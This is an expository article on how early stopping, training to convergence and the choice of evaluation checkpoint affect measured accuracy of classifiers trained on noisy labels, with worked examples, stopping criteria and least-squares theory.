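# Early stopping versus training to convergence under label noise: how the evaluation point changes measured generalisation

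## Noisy labels and the points at which a model can be scored

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training before the model has fitted its training data as closely as it could. The alternative is to train to convergence, when further training no longer changes the model much. In practice, researchers approximate convergence with a long, fixed training budget. The choice often matters little when the training labels are accurate, but when some are wrong, it can change the same network's measured accuracy by tens of percentage points and change which of two methods looks better.

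The models are mostly classifiers, neural networks that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Training requires examples whose class someone has already recorded, and these recorded classes are the labels. The network outputs a probability for every class, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical parameters) in small steps to make the recorded labels more probable. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Engineers usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each epoch or so. Each checkpoint is a complete working model with its own accuracy.

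Generalisation is performance on examples that the network did not train on, so measuring it requires setting data aside. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Generalization* describes the usual division into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing among candidate models, and a test set for estimating the error of the chosen model. The test set must be separate because selection is also a form of fitting, and part of the chosen model's validation score is due to luck. The chapter's rule is never to use test data for selection. It also acknowledges that practice is less clear-cut, and that the accuracies reported in the book are really validation accuracies because it has no true test set. Picking a checkpoint is also model selection, since a run of 200 epochs yields about 200 candidate models.

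### Forms of label noise

Label noise means wrong or unpredictable labels, and the noise rate is the fraction of examples affected. An unpredictable label can still be correct. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting patient mortality, where the available data do not fully determine the outcome.

In most experiments, the experimenters corrupt a known share of the labels in a dataset they assume is correctly labelled, so they know which labels are wrong. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. Pair-flip noise sends all the wrong labels for a class to one other class, so that every mislabelled 3 becomes a 4, for example. In both cases the error depends only on the true class. Input-dependent noise also depends on the individual example, so a badly written 7 is more likely than a neat 7 to be labelled as a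 1. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, note that such noise may contain learnable patterns. This matters for early stopping because a network could learn annotators' consistent errors as early as it learns any other pattern.

Human annotation error is probably a mixture of all these forms. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, offer some evidence of what it resembles. They trained networks to 50% training accuracy and measured the loss on each example, which is high when the network assigns the recorded label a low probability. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, wrong labels had distinctly higher losses than right ones under 40% symmetric noise. The losses overlapped closely under 40% pair-flip noise, and also in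 FOOD-101N, a collection of food photographs with 18.4% real-world noise. In this one respect, real errors looked more like pair-flip noise than like symmetric noise, which is the easiest to simulate.

A stated noise rate of 40% can mean at least two things. Some experimenters select 40% of the examples and give each a label drawn only from the wrong classes. Others draw the new label uniformly from all the classes, which sometimes restores the true one. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses the second method. With N classes and a nominal rate ρ, the share of labels that are actually wrong is then ρ(N − 1)/N on average. For ten classes and a nominal 40%, an average of 64% of the examples in each class keep the correct label, and 4% receive the label of each of the nine other classes.

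| Relabelling rule | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Commonest single wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, true label excluded | 60% | 40% | 4.4% |
| Symmetric, true label may return | 64% | 36% | 4% |
| Pair-flip | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The last column shows why the form of the noise matters as much as its rate. Under symmetric noise, the true class remains much more common than any single wrong class even at a rate of 80%, when it has 20% of the labels and each wrong class has 8.9%. Under pair-flip noise at 40%, the true class has 60% of the labels and a single wrong class has the other 40%, and above 50% the wrong class has the majority.

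At a nominal noise rate of 100%, the two symmetric rules produce different tasks. Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on handwritten digits with every label replaced. When the new label could be any of the ten digits, test accuracy was 10.1%, which is chance level. When it could be any digit except the true one, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The labels in the second dataset were still informative because they were never correct, and the network learned to avoid the right answer.

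### What happens during training

The same study's main experiment trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Training ran for 200 epochs with Adam, a common training algorithm. The label noise was symmetric, with the true label excluded. Baygorrea and Gomes repeated each condition with ten random seeds and scored the networks against the correct test labels. The results below are averages over the seeds.

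| Wrong training labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Accuracy after 200 epochs | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109.1 | 98.5% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 11.8 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 30.6 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 51.8 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 66.3 |

In the 40% row, the network at epoch 5 assigned the true class to 95.7% of the wrongly labelled training images. Its accuracy against the training labels was 59.1%, almost exactly the share that were correct. Then it began to fit the errors. The memorised fraction, the share of wrongly labelled training examples on which the model predicts the wrong label it was given, passed 10% at epoch 12, 50% at epoch 20 and 90% at about epoch 45, and ended at 98%. Test accuracy fell as this fraction rose. The final accuracies in the table are close to the share of correct training labels,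 which is roughly the accuracy one would get by giving each test image the label of the most similar training image.

The usual explanation is that correct labels agree with one another. Thousands of images of a 3 that carry the label 3 push the weights in a common direction, while the effects of wrong labels scattered over nine classes largely cancel out, so the network can fit those labels only one by one. The network therefore learns what examples share before it learns individual exceptions. Learning the exceptions can also disturb what it learned earlier. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, tracked a larger image network and found that the test error reached a minimum, rose, and then settled. After the minimum, the network failed to consistently classify more than half of the correctly labelled training examples over eight successive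 epochs.

This account developed in 2016 and 2017. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10, 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Standard networks still reached zero training error, taking only modestly longer than with the true labels, while their test accuracy stayed at chance. On ImageNet, with well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. These networks could evidently memorise a whole dataset, which raised the question of whether they also learned from real data by memorising. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that they did not. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined. They also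 trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. With real data, many examples were classified correctly nearly every time or incorrectly nearly every time, which showed that some were easier than others. These differences in difficulty were much weaker when the data were noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the random-label result as the core of the puzzle of why deep networks generalise.

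The timing of memorisation depends on the form of the noise. Song and colleagues found that a network on CIFAR-100 memorised pair-flip errors sooner than symmetric ones. The digit experiments agree. At 40% noise, the memorised fraction reached one half at epoch 12.2 for pair-flip noise and epoch 20.1 for symmetric noise. Part of this difference comes from the measure. After one epoch, the pair-flip fraction was already 21%, but 19.4% would have matched by chance, because the network predicted the neighbouring digit for part of each class regardless of which images had flipped labels. Correcting for chance changes the two times to 17.4 and 20.2 epochs, which reduces the gap from 7.9 epochs to 2.8.

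### Four scores for one run

When test accuracy rises and then falls during training, there are several defensible figures to report as the model's accuracy. The figures below are all clean test accuracies, measured on held-out examples whose labels the researchers take to be correct.

Peak accuracy is the highest clean test accuracy at any checkpoint. Identifying that checkpoint requires the test labels, so a practitioner could not have known to select it. Peak accuracy is also biased slightly upward. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 0.36 points, and the best of 200 checkpoints owes its score partly to chance. This bias is trivial compared with a fall of thirty points, but it matters when two methods are half a point apart. Zhang and colleagues printed the best test accuracy in brackets beside some of their final ImageNet figures and said only that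 early stopping could "potentially" help. They explain in a footnote that a rigorous statement would need a second, isolated test set.

Validation-selected accuracy avoids that objection. It is the test accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data, often found with a patience rule, which ends training after a set number of checks without improvement. It cannot exceed the peak accuracy, and the gap depends on the validation set. Yuan and colleagues point out that examples held out for validation cannot be used for training and that, if they come from the same noisy source as the rest, their labels are an unreliable basis for choosing a checkpoint.

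Last-epoch accuracy is the test accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget, often averaged over the last few epochs. It is hard to manipulate after the fact because no checkpoint is selected, but it depends on the budget. The digit networks at 40% noise would have scored about 96% with a budget of five epochs and 66% with a budget of 200.

The remaining score is the accuracy at interpolation, the point at which the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones. It is easily confused with last-epoch accuracy, but the two can differ. Baygorrea and Gomes counted a run as interpolating once it reached 99.9% training accuracy. None of the noisy runs in the table above, all trained with Adam, reached that threshold within 200 epochs, although at every noise rate the networks had on average memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels. With plain stochastic gradient descent with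 momentum, every run reached it, the noisy ones at a median of 113 to 122 epochs.

Studies also differ on what fitting every label means. Some require zero classification error, which means that the recorded label is the most probable class on every training example, while others require zero loss. The usual loss for one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. If *p* is 0.5 and no other class exceeds 0.3, the network classifies the example correctly, but the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99 and reaches zero only in the limit as *p* approaches 1. Training therefore continues to change a network that no longer makes any training errors. Arpit and colleagues note that this loss pushes training examples away from the decision boundary even after the network classifies them correctly. In the digit experiments, all the noisy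 runs with gradient descent passed 99.9% accuracy, but none reached an average loss of 0.001 by epoch 200. Depending on the definition, a result about networks "at interpolation" may thus concern an earlier or a much later state of the same run.

### When two models change places

The stopping gap of a run is its peak accuracy minus its last-epoch accuracy. It is zero if the last checkpoint is the best one, which can happen even with noisy labels because in some settings test error falls a second time late in training (double descent). Zhang and colleagues write in their textbook that early stopping tends not to improve results significantly when labels are free of noise and the classes are truly separable, but that it is crucial when labels are noisy. The clean digit runs, which had a gap of 0.1 points, fit that advice. The 2016 ImageNet experiments fit it less well, since runs on the original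 labels with no added noise had gaps of 3 to 5 points when data augmentation and dropout were switched off.

A large gap does not by itself upset a comparison. If two methods both lose thirty points by the end, their order stays the same. Let *A* be the model that leads at the peak, and write *P* for peak accuracy and *G* for the stopping gap. Last-epoch accuracy is *P* − *G*, so *B* is ahead at the end exactly when

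$$G_A - G_B > P_A - P_B.$$

The ranking reverses when *A*'s stopping gap exceeds *B*'s by more than *A*'s lead at the peak. Suppose, for example, that *A* peaks at 85% and ends at 70%, while *B* peaks at 82% and ends at 78%. The gaps of 15 and 4 points differ by 11, more than *A*'s 3-point lead, so *B* finishes 8 points ahead. The same rule applies to any stopping point other than the last epoch, with the shortfall from the peak replacing the gap. If a validation rule stopped *A* one point below its peak and *B* half a point below, *A* would remain ahead, at 84% against 81.5%.

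The condition often fails in real data. In the ImageNet experiments, a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as its only regulariser peaked at 72.57% accuracy and ended at 67.18%, while one with no regulariser peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%. The first network's accuracy fell by 2 points more, but it had led by 9.4 at the peak, so it was still ahead at the end. The ranking is more likely to reverse when the peaks are close together and one method mainly slows memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, could sharply limit the fitting of random labels while only slightly reducing validation accuracy on real ones. Compared with a network that has no protection against label noise, a method like that might show almost no advantage at the peak and a very large one after 200 epochs.

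An accuracy figure therefore depends on both the model and the stopping procedure. A team that can set aside some reliably labelled examples for validation needs the accuracy of the checkpoint it selects. A team that cannot select a checkpoint and will train for a fixed schedule needs the last-epoch accuracy. A theorist studying whether fitting wrong labels does harm needs the accuracy of a network that has fitted them. Published comparisons often report only one of these figures, so it remains unclear which procedure suits which question and how often the results differ.

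## How stopping points are chosen and reported

Early stopping requires choosing when to end training and which checkpoint to keep. The textbook rule ends training the first time the validation error is higher than at the previous check, and keeps the weights from that previous check. This works well if the validation error falls smoothly to a single minimum and then rises. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, pointed out that real curves almost always have several minima. In one run on a small dataset called glass, the validation error passed through 16 minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have saved most of the training time but given a validation error 1.1% higher.

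### Prechelt's three criteria

Prechelt defined three families of stopping rules that tolerate some bumps in the validation error curve. Here $E_{va}(t)$ is the average validation error after epoch $t$, $E_{tr}(t)$ is the average training error, and $E_{opt}(t)$ is the lowest validation error up to epoch $t$. "Error" means the quantity that training minimises, not the share of examples that the network gets wrong. In Prechelt's experiments, it was the squared difference between the network's output and the target.

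The first family uses the generalisation loss, which is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest so far:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

The rule $GL_\alpha$ stops training as soon as $GL(t)$ is greater than a threshold $\alpha$.

The second family makes allowance for runs that are still improving quickly on the training data, since Prechelt assumed that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse itself at that stage. It divides training into strips of $k$ epochs and measures progress within each strip:

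$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')}{k \cdot \min_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')} - 1\right)$$

A $P_k(t)$ of 50 means that the average training error during the strip was 5% above the lowest in the strip. The rule $PQ_\alpha$ stops training when the quotient $GL(t)/P_k(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$, so a given rise in validation error is more likely to trigger it once progress has slowed.

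The third family counts rises in validation error and ignores their size. $UP_s$ stops training when the error has risen in $s$ successive strips. Prechelt used strips of five epochs and checked the validation error at the end of each. Since none of the rules is certain to end a run, he also stopped training when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

The invented curve below shows how far apart the rules can be.

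| Epoch | Validation error | Generalisation loss (%) | Progress | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.410 | 2.50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.380 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.384 | 1.05 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.386 | 1.58 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 35 | 0.370 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.374 | 1.08 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 45 | 0.372 | 0.54 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.390 | 5.41 | 3 | 1.80 |

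With a threshold of 2%, the generalisation-loss rule stops training at epoch 15, as does the textbook rule. $UP_2$ continues past the single rise in validation error at epoch 15 and stops at epoch 30, after two consecutive rises. $PQ_1$ stops at epoch 50, where the quotient first exceeds 1. Under all of Prechelt's criteria, the final model is the checkpoint with the lowest validation error so far, so the generalisation-loss rule, $UP_2$ and $PQ_1$ yield the checkpoints from epochs 10, 20 and 35, with errors of 0.400, 0.380 and 0.370 respectively.

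Patience is similar to $UP_s$, but it counts checks since the last new minimum. With a patience of three checks, this run would end at epoch 50, because none of the checks at epochs 40, 45 and 50 improves on epoch 35. $UP_3$ would let it continue, because the error fell slightly between epochs 40 and 45.

### What slower stopping buys

Prechelt compared the rules by training small networks on 12 real problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each. Three random splits of each problem, 12 network shapes and three runs per combination gave 1,296 training runs. Prechelt recorded where each of 14 criteria would have stopped every run, so all the criteria were compared on the same curves.

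Slower stopping criteria gave slightly better networks. Average test error was about 4% lower with $PQ_3$, one of the slowest criteria, than with $UP_2$, the fastest, but training took about four times as long. The 4% is a relative reduction in squared error, so it does not translate directly into points of accuracy. In 59% of runs, $UP_2$ reached the lowest validation error found by any of the 14 criteria, and $PQ_3$ did so in 80%. Much of the extra time was wasted, because $PQ_3$ trained on average for about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint it kept.

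Prechelt advised using a fast criterion unless a gain of that size justifies the longer training. For the best average result from a single run, he preferred $UP$ rules, or $PQ$ rules if the network overfits very little. The $GL$ rules suited people who train several networks and keep the one with the best validation error, but they did badly on a problem about buildings. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a longer account of the same experiments, notes that one version of this dataset was the only one split chronologically instead of randomly. A validation set that differs systematically from the training data can evidently make a stopping rule perform badly, and wrong validation labels are another source of such a difference.

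These experiments used no deliberately corrupted labels, and the networks were tiny by current standards, so the fourfold and 4% figures may not carry over to large networks trained on noisy data. Prechelt went back to the best checkpoint, so a slow criterion lengthened training without reducing validation performance. This practice matters more for large networks trained on noisy data, because a team that trains for just as long and keeps the last checkpoint could lose tens of points of accuracy when the network memorises wrong labels.

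### Scores from the end of training

Research on noisy labels has mostly developed its own conventions, more for which accuracy to report than for when to stop training. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks side by side for 200 epochs and reported the average test accuracy over the last ten. Each network picks the examples in each small batch on which its own loss is lowest, since these are more likely to have correct labels, and the other network trains on them.

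Han and colleagues argued that a good robust method should stop or reduce the late decline in test accuracy. That is why the end of the run is scored, since a score taken at the peak would miss most of the benefit. On handwritten digits with 45% pair-flip noise, their standard network averaged 56.5% test accuracy over the last ten epochs, close to the 55% of training labels that were correct, while Co-teaching averaged 87.6%.

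Averaging accuracy over the last ten epochs smooths out fluctuations between checkpoints. The average estimates the accuracy of a typical checkpoint near the end of the schedule, but it is not the accuracy of any single model that someone could use. If accuracy is still falling, the average is also slightly higher than the final accuracy. A steady fall of 0.3 points per epoch, for instance, puts it 1.35 points above the last checkpoint.

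A stricter convention is to fix the training budget and score only the final checkpoint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, adopted it for one of the three model selection methods in their benchmark, DomainBed. The benchmark tests a different problem, whether a model works on data from a source it has not seen, such as a new hospital. Model selection is difficult for a similar reason, though, because the available validation data do not match the data on which the model will be judged. The method lets researchers choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) using data from the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only 20 queries per algorithm, one for each setting tried, and ruled out early stopping by training every model for the same number of steps and considering only the last checkpoint.

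They set this limit because unrestricted access to test data makes a result meaningless. In the extreme case, a researcher could train on the test data. Even with the limit, they did not consider the procedure a valid benchmark, and they asked researchers to label such results clearly. They also recommended that anyone who proposes an algorithm specify how to select the model. This would also make sense for noisy-label methods, where the stopping rule can matter as much as the training method.

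The final checkpoint's score is hard to manipulate, and it measures the whole recipe, including the length of training and the learning-rate schedule. That makes it a fair estimate for someone who will follow the recipe exactly, but a poor basis for comparing figures across papers. Han and colleagues' last ten epochs were 191 to 200, while other noisy-label studies of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have ended at epoch 60, 100 or 300.

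Training can instead stop once the network has fitted the labels, as judged by a criterion such as Baygorrea and Gomes's threshold for interpolation, rather than after a fixed duration. The score then shows how a model performs after fitting the wrong labels, and a slow optimiser cannot appear robust merely because training ended before it had fitted them. This stopping rule does not suit every method. Co-teaching withholds examples with high loss, so a network trained that way might never fit the wrong labels, and the run would need some other limit.

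### The best epoch on the test set

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, used peak accuracy as their main measure. They built training sets in which a controlled share of the images were incorrect web search results, and compared eight training methods at ten noise levels. For each method and level, they searched over hyperparameters and reported the highest accuracy the best trial reached at any point in training. They used the same images to select this maximum and to compute the reported score. They said the practice followed earlier work, and they put the accuracy at the end of training in an appendix.

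Peak accuracy estimates the best accuracy a training run can reach if it is stopped at the right moment. It is therefore useful for judging whether a method helps a network learn better features rather than merely delaying memorisation. Using it also avoids penalising a method for an unsuitable training length.

The size of the upward bias in this estimate depends on the test set and on the number of checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint has a true accuracy of 80%. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

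$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000}} = 0.004,$$

or 0.4 percentage points. Now take ten checkpoints that are all equally good, and assume that their measurement errors are independent and roughly normal. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would appear about 0.6 points better than it is. For 200 checkpoints the excess would be about 1.1 points. A smaller test set makes this worse. With the 5,000 images in one of Jiang and colleagues' two test sets, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 0.57 points, and the best of ten would gain nearly 0.9.

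Real checkpoints gain less than this because researchers score them all on the same images. A test set that happens to contain many easy images raises every checkpoint's accuracy without changing which one comes first. The ranking depends only on images that some checkpoints classify correctly and others don't. Suppose that for any two checkpoints, 5% of the images are classified correctly by only one of them, and each checkpoint is correct on half of these. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then 0.22 points, compared with 0.57 if their errors were independent. The correlation between their scores is 0.84, and the expected gain for the best of ten falls from 0.6 points to about 0.24. The 0.6 figure is therefore at the high end for ten equally good checkpoints. A sharp peak in accuracy during the run reduces the gain further, because most checkpoints are then too inaccurate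 to come first.

A gain of a few tenths of a point from choosing the epoch by test accuracy can still decide a close comparison if some methods gain more than others. A method whose accuracy fluctuates between epochs has more chances of a lucky high score than one with a smooth curve, and running more hyperparameter trials adds further chances. Researchers could remove this bias by choosing the epoch on half of the test images and reporting accuracy on the other half. The choice would still depend on correctly labelled data, which a practitioner with a noisy dataset may not have.

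In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) reported both the best test accuracy over all epochs and the average over the last ten for each method in their main CIFAR experiments. Their method separates training examples whose labels are probably correct from those whose labels are probably wrong, then discards the probably wrong labels but continues to learn from the images. The two accuracy figures closely approximate the stopping gap and help distinguish methods that raise peak accuracy from those that prevent the later decline. Both come from the same run, so reporting them together requires only an extra column in the table. However, neither figure shows what the accuracy would have been if a validation set had been used to choose the stopping point. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight of one term in the loss instead.

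### Stopping on validation data

Validation-selected accuracy comes closest to what a practitioner would obtain, because it reflects any accuracy lost in finding the checkpoint. Holding out data to choose a checkpoint was already common when *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) proposed to avoid it by using statistics of the gradients that the training algorithm uses to update the weights. For real applications, Prechelt suggested finding a reasonable stopping time with held-out data, then retraining from scratch on all the data, including the held-out examples. This assumes the best stopping time stays roughly the same when the training set grows.

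Patience is a common way to automate the search. Math2Market's *Stopping Criterion*, for example, describes software in which the user sets the patience in epochs and can monitor the validation loss, a measure of how well the predicted and true regions of an image overlap, or both. Han and colleagues and Li and colleagues used runs of fixed length in their CIFAR experiments instead of patience. A result obtained with patience is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the size of the validation set, the source of its labels and the monitored quantity.

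The choice of which quantity to monitor matters because validation loss and validation accuracy can be best at different epochs. Prechelt's criteria use the loss, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz select the model with the highest validation accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether the network gives the recorded label the highest probability. The usual loss, −ln *p*, depends on the probability *p* given to that label, and becomes very large when the network is confidently wrong. In the following invented example, all correctly classified images at a given epoch share one value of *p*, and all misclassified images share another.

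| Epoch | Validation accuracy | *p* when correct | *p* when wrong | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 84% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

Someone monitoring accuracy would keep epoch 20, when the network classifies more images correctly, but someone monitoring loss would keep epoch 10 because the remaining mistakes at epoch 20 are much more confident and each has a loss of 4.6 instead of 1.6. Networks tend to grow more confident as training continues, so the loss can start to rise while accuracy is still improving.

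Validation accuracy and validation loss can both be reasonable criteria for choosing a stopping point. Accuracy suits a paper whose published figure is an accuracy. If the model's probabilities will inform decisions, as in medicine, the confident mistakes at epoch 20 matter, and the loss penalises them. Accuracy is also coarse on a small validation set. With 1,000 images, it moves in steps of 0.1 points and has a standard error of about 1.3 points near 80%, so several epochs may tie, and the result may depend on whether the software keeps the first or the last of them.

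### Papers that leave the epoch unstated

Some protocols give the length of training but not which checkpoint produced the published accuracy. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images, creating the CIFAR-N datasets, which have become a benchmark for human label noise. They trained most methods for 100 epochs and averaged five runs, but did not state which epoch they scored.

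This omission makes one of their main results harder to interpret. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 40.2% of the human labels are wrong, standard training reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 86.7% on synthetic errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised the human errors more easily. If both accuracy figures come from the peak, human errors make the classes harder to learn in the first place. If both come from the last epoch, part of the nine-point difference may only reflect faster memorisation, which early stopping could avoid.

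In *Step-E*, Du (2025) used the same benchmark to test a method that drops a growing share of high-loss examples during training. Du trained for 60 epochs and averaged three runs on CIFAR-100N. In describing the main results, Du says that detection of wrong labels was measured at the final epoch, but doesn't say which epoch was used for test accuracy. The final epoch would be a natural choice, since the share of dropped examples reaches its maximum only then.

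Standard training on CIFAR-100N scored 43.3% in Du's experiments and 55.5% in Wei and colleagues'. Du used a smaller network and a shorter schedule, and the difference was even larger with correct labels (60.5% against 76.7%), so the 12-point difference cannot be attributed to the choice of epoch alone. The published figures are not enough to work out how much the evaluation point contributed.

Tables that combine results from several papers may also mix evaluation points. One row may contain a peak and the next an average over the last epochs, and a reader would have to check each original protocol to find out. Li and colleagues copied the results for competing methods from the original publications in their comparison on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs from shopping websites. Jiang and colleagues did the same for most of the methods in their CIFAR comparison.

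Even a complete survey of protocols could not show whether the choice of evaluation point changed any finding, because that depends on the models' peaks and stopping gaps, which are not part of a protocol. Testing whether a finding reverses requires scores from the same runs at two or more evaluation points.

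## What mathematical theory says about when to stop

For some simple models, algebra gives the exact expected error at every moment of training, including the best stopping point and the endpoint. The simplest case is linear regression under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The labels are numbers with random noise added to each, and the error is the average squared error, or risk. Results about incorrect class labels and accuracy build on the same algebra.

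### Least squares in one direction

Suppose a model has one coefficient to learn. Its true value is θ, but because of noise the training data favour a slightly different value, θ + e. The coefficient starts at zero and moves towards θ + e at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. After time *t*, a fraction *u* = exp(−*kt*) of the distance remains, where *k* is the learning rate of that direction. The coefficient is then (1 − *u*)(θ + e), and it misses the true value by −*u*θ + (1 − *u*)e. Squaring this and averaging over the noise, which has mean zero, gives a risk of

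$$R = b + s\,u^2 + v\,(1-u)^2.$$

The signal *s* is the error when the model has learned none of the direction, and the fitted noise *v* is the error when it has fitted the direction completely. The constant *b* is error that training cannot remove, for instance because the model lacks a relevant input. As *u* shrinks from 1 to 0, the signal term falls and the noise term rises.

The derivative with respect to *u* is 2*su* − 2*v*(1 − *u*), which is zero at

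$$u = \frac{v}{s+v}.$$

Substituting this value gives the lowest risk, *b* + *sv*/(*s* + *v*). At the end of training *u* is 0 and the risk is *b* + *v*. In any single direction with noise, stopping at the best time therefore lowers the squared error by *v*²/(*s* + *v*). The best time is ln(1 + *s*/*v*)/*k*. Noisier labels make it earlier, and more training examples make it later because they reduce *v*.

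The ranking of two models can reverse under this formula. For example, model A could have *s* = 1, *b* = 0 and *v* = 1, and model B could have *s* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.5. B might be a version of A with some useful inputs removed, so that it can learn at most 70% of the signal but fits only half as much noise. The table assumes that both learn at the same rate.

| *kt* | *u* | Risk of A | Risk of B |
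|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 (best for A) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.88 (best for B) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| End of training | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A has the lower error when each is stopped at its own best point (0.50 against 0.59), but B has the lower error at the end of training (0.80 against 1.00). A's error rises by 0.50 between its best stop and the end, while B's rises by only 0.21, and the difference of 0.29 exceeds A's lead of 0.09. The curves cross at exactly twice A's best stopping time, so a modest overrun is enough to reverse the ranking.

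### Many directions, one stopping time

A model with many coefficients has a signal, a noise term and a learning rate for each direction, and its risk is the sum:

$$R(t) = b + \sum_i \left[ s_i e^{-2k_i t} + v_i\left(1-e^{-k_i t}\right)^2 \right].$$

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that the expected error of the estimated coefficients has exactly this form, with *b* equal to zero. The model learns fastest in the directions in which the inputs vary most. Each direction has its own ideal stopping time, but training stops in all of them at once, so the best shared time is usually a compromise.

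Having several directions also matters for accuracy. If a classifier with a single direction starts from zero and assigns classes by the sign of its output, training longer makes the output larger without changing its sign, so its accuracy is the same at every stopping time. With several directions, training changes their relative weights, and some inputs move from one class to the other.

The sum can also produce double descent over training time. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) gives an example with two features that have equal signals of 2.25, but the second varies so little that the model learns it about 44 times more slowly. The table below uses the paper's settings and an assumed fitted noise of 2.25 in each direction. It leaves out the constant *b*.

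| Iteration | Risk from fast feature | Risk from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 14 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3.31 |
| 80 | 2.18 | 1.90 | 4.07 |
| 616 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 3.38 |
| End of training | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

Each feature's risk falls once and then rises. The total risk falls, rises and falls again because the two features reach their minima at different times. In this example, it then rises again as the model fits the noise in the slow feature. The first minimum of the total is slightly lower than the second. With fitted noise of 1 in each direction, the second minimum would be much lower than the first (1.69 against 2.82), and a patience rule that stopped after the first rise would miss it.

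Heckel and Yilmaz proposed changing the step sizes so that all the features reach their minima at the same time. Their formula makes the remaining fraction in every direction equal to *v*/(*s* + *v*) at the chosen time, which is the optimum for a single direction. In the example, a step size 44 times larger for the slow feature would cut the best total risk from 3.31 to 2.25. A poor early-stopping score can therefore result from badly matched learning speeds as well as from a weak model.

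This account competes with an earlier conjecture that training longer has an effect like using a larger model. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. The last layer learned faster than the others, and giving it a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, slowing the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. These results support their explanation, although their theory covers neither network. They did prove an upper bound on the error of a two-layer network, made of overlapping U-shaped trade-offs. However, the proof requires a width that grows with at least the tenth power of the number of examples, and the true error need not follow the shape of the bound.

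### Early stopping and ridge regression

Ridge regression limits overfitting by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the squared size of the coefficients, and then training to convergence. In a direction with learning rate *k*, ridge keeps a fraction *k*/(*k* + λ) of the fully fitted coefficient, while gradient flow stopped at time *t* keeps 1 − exp(−*kt*). Both shrink coefficients most in directions where *k* is small. Setting λ = 1/*t* makes the two fractions roughly match. For example, when *kt* = 1, ridge keeps 50% and gradient flow keeps 63%.

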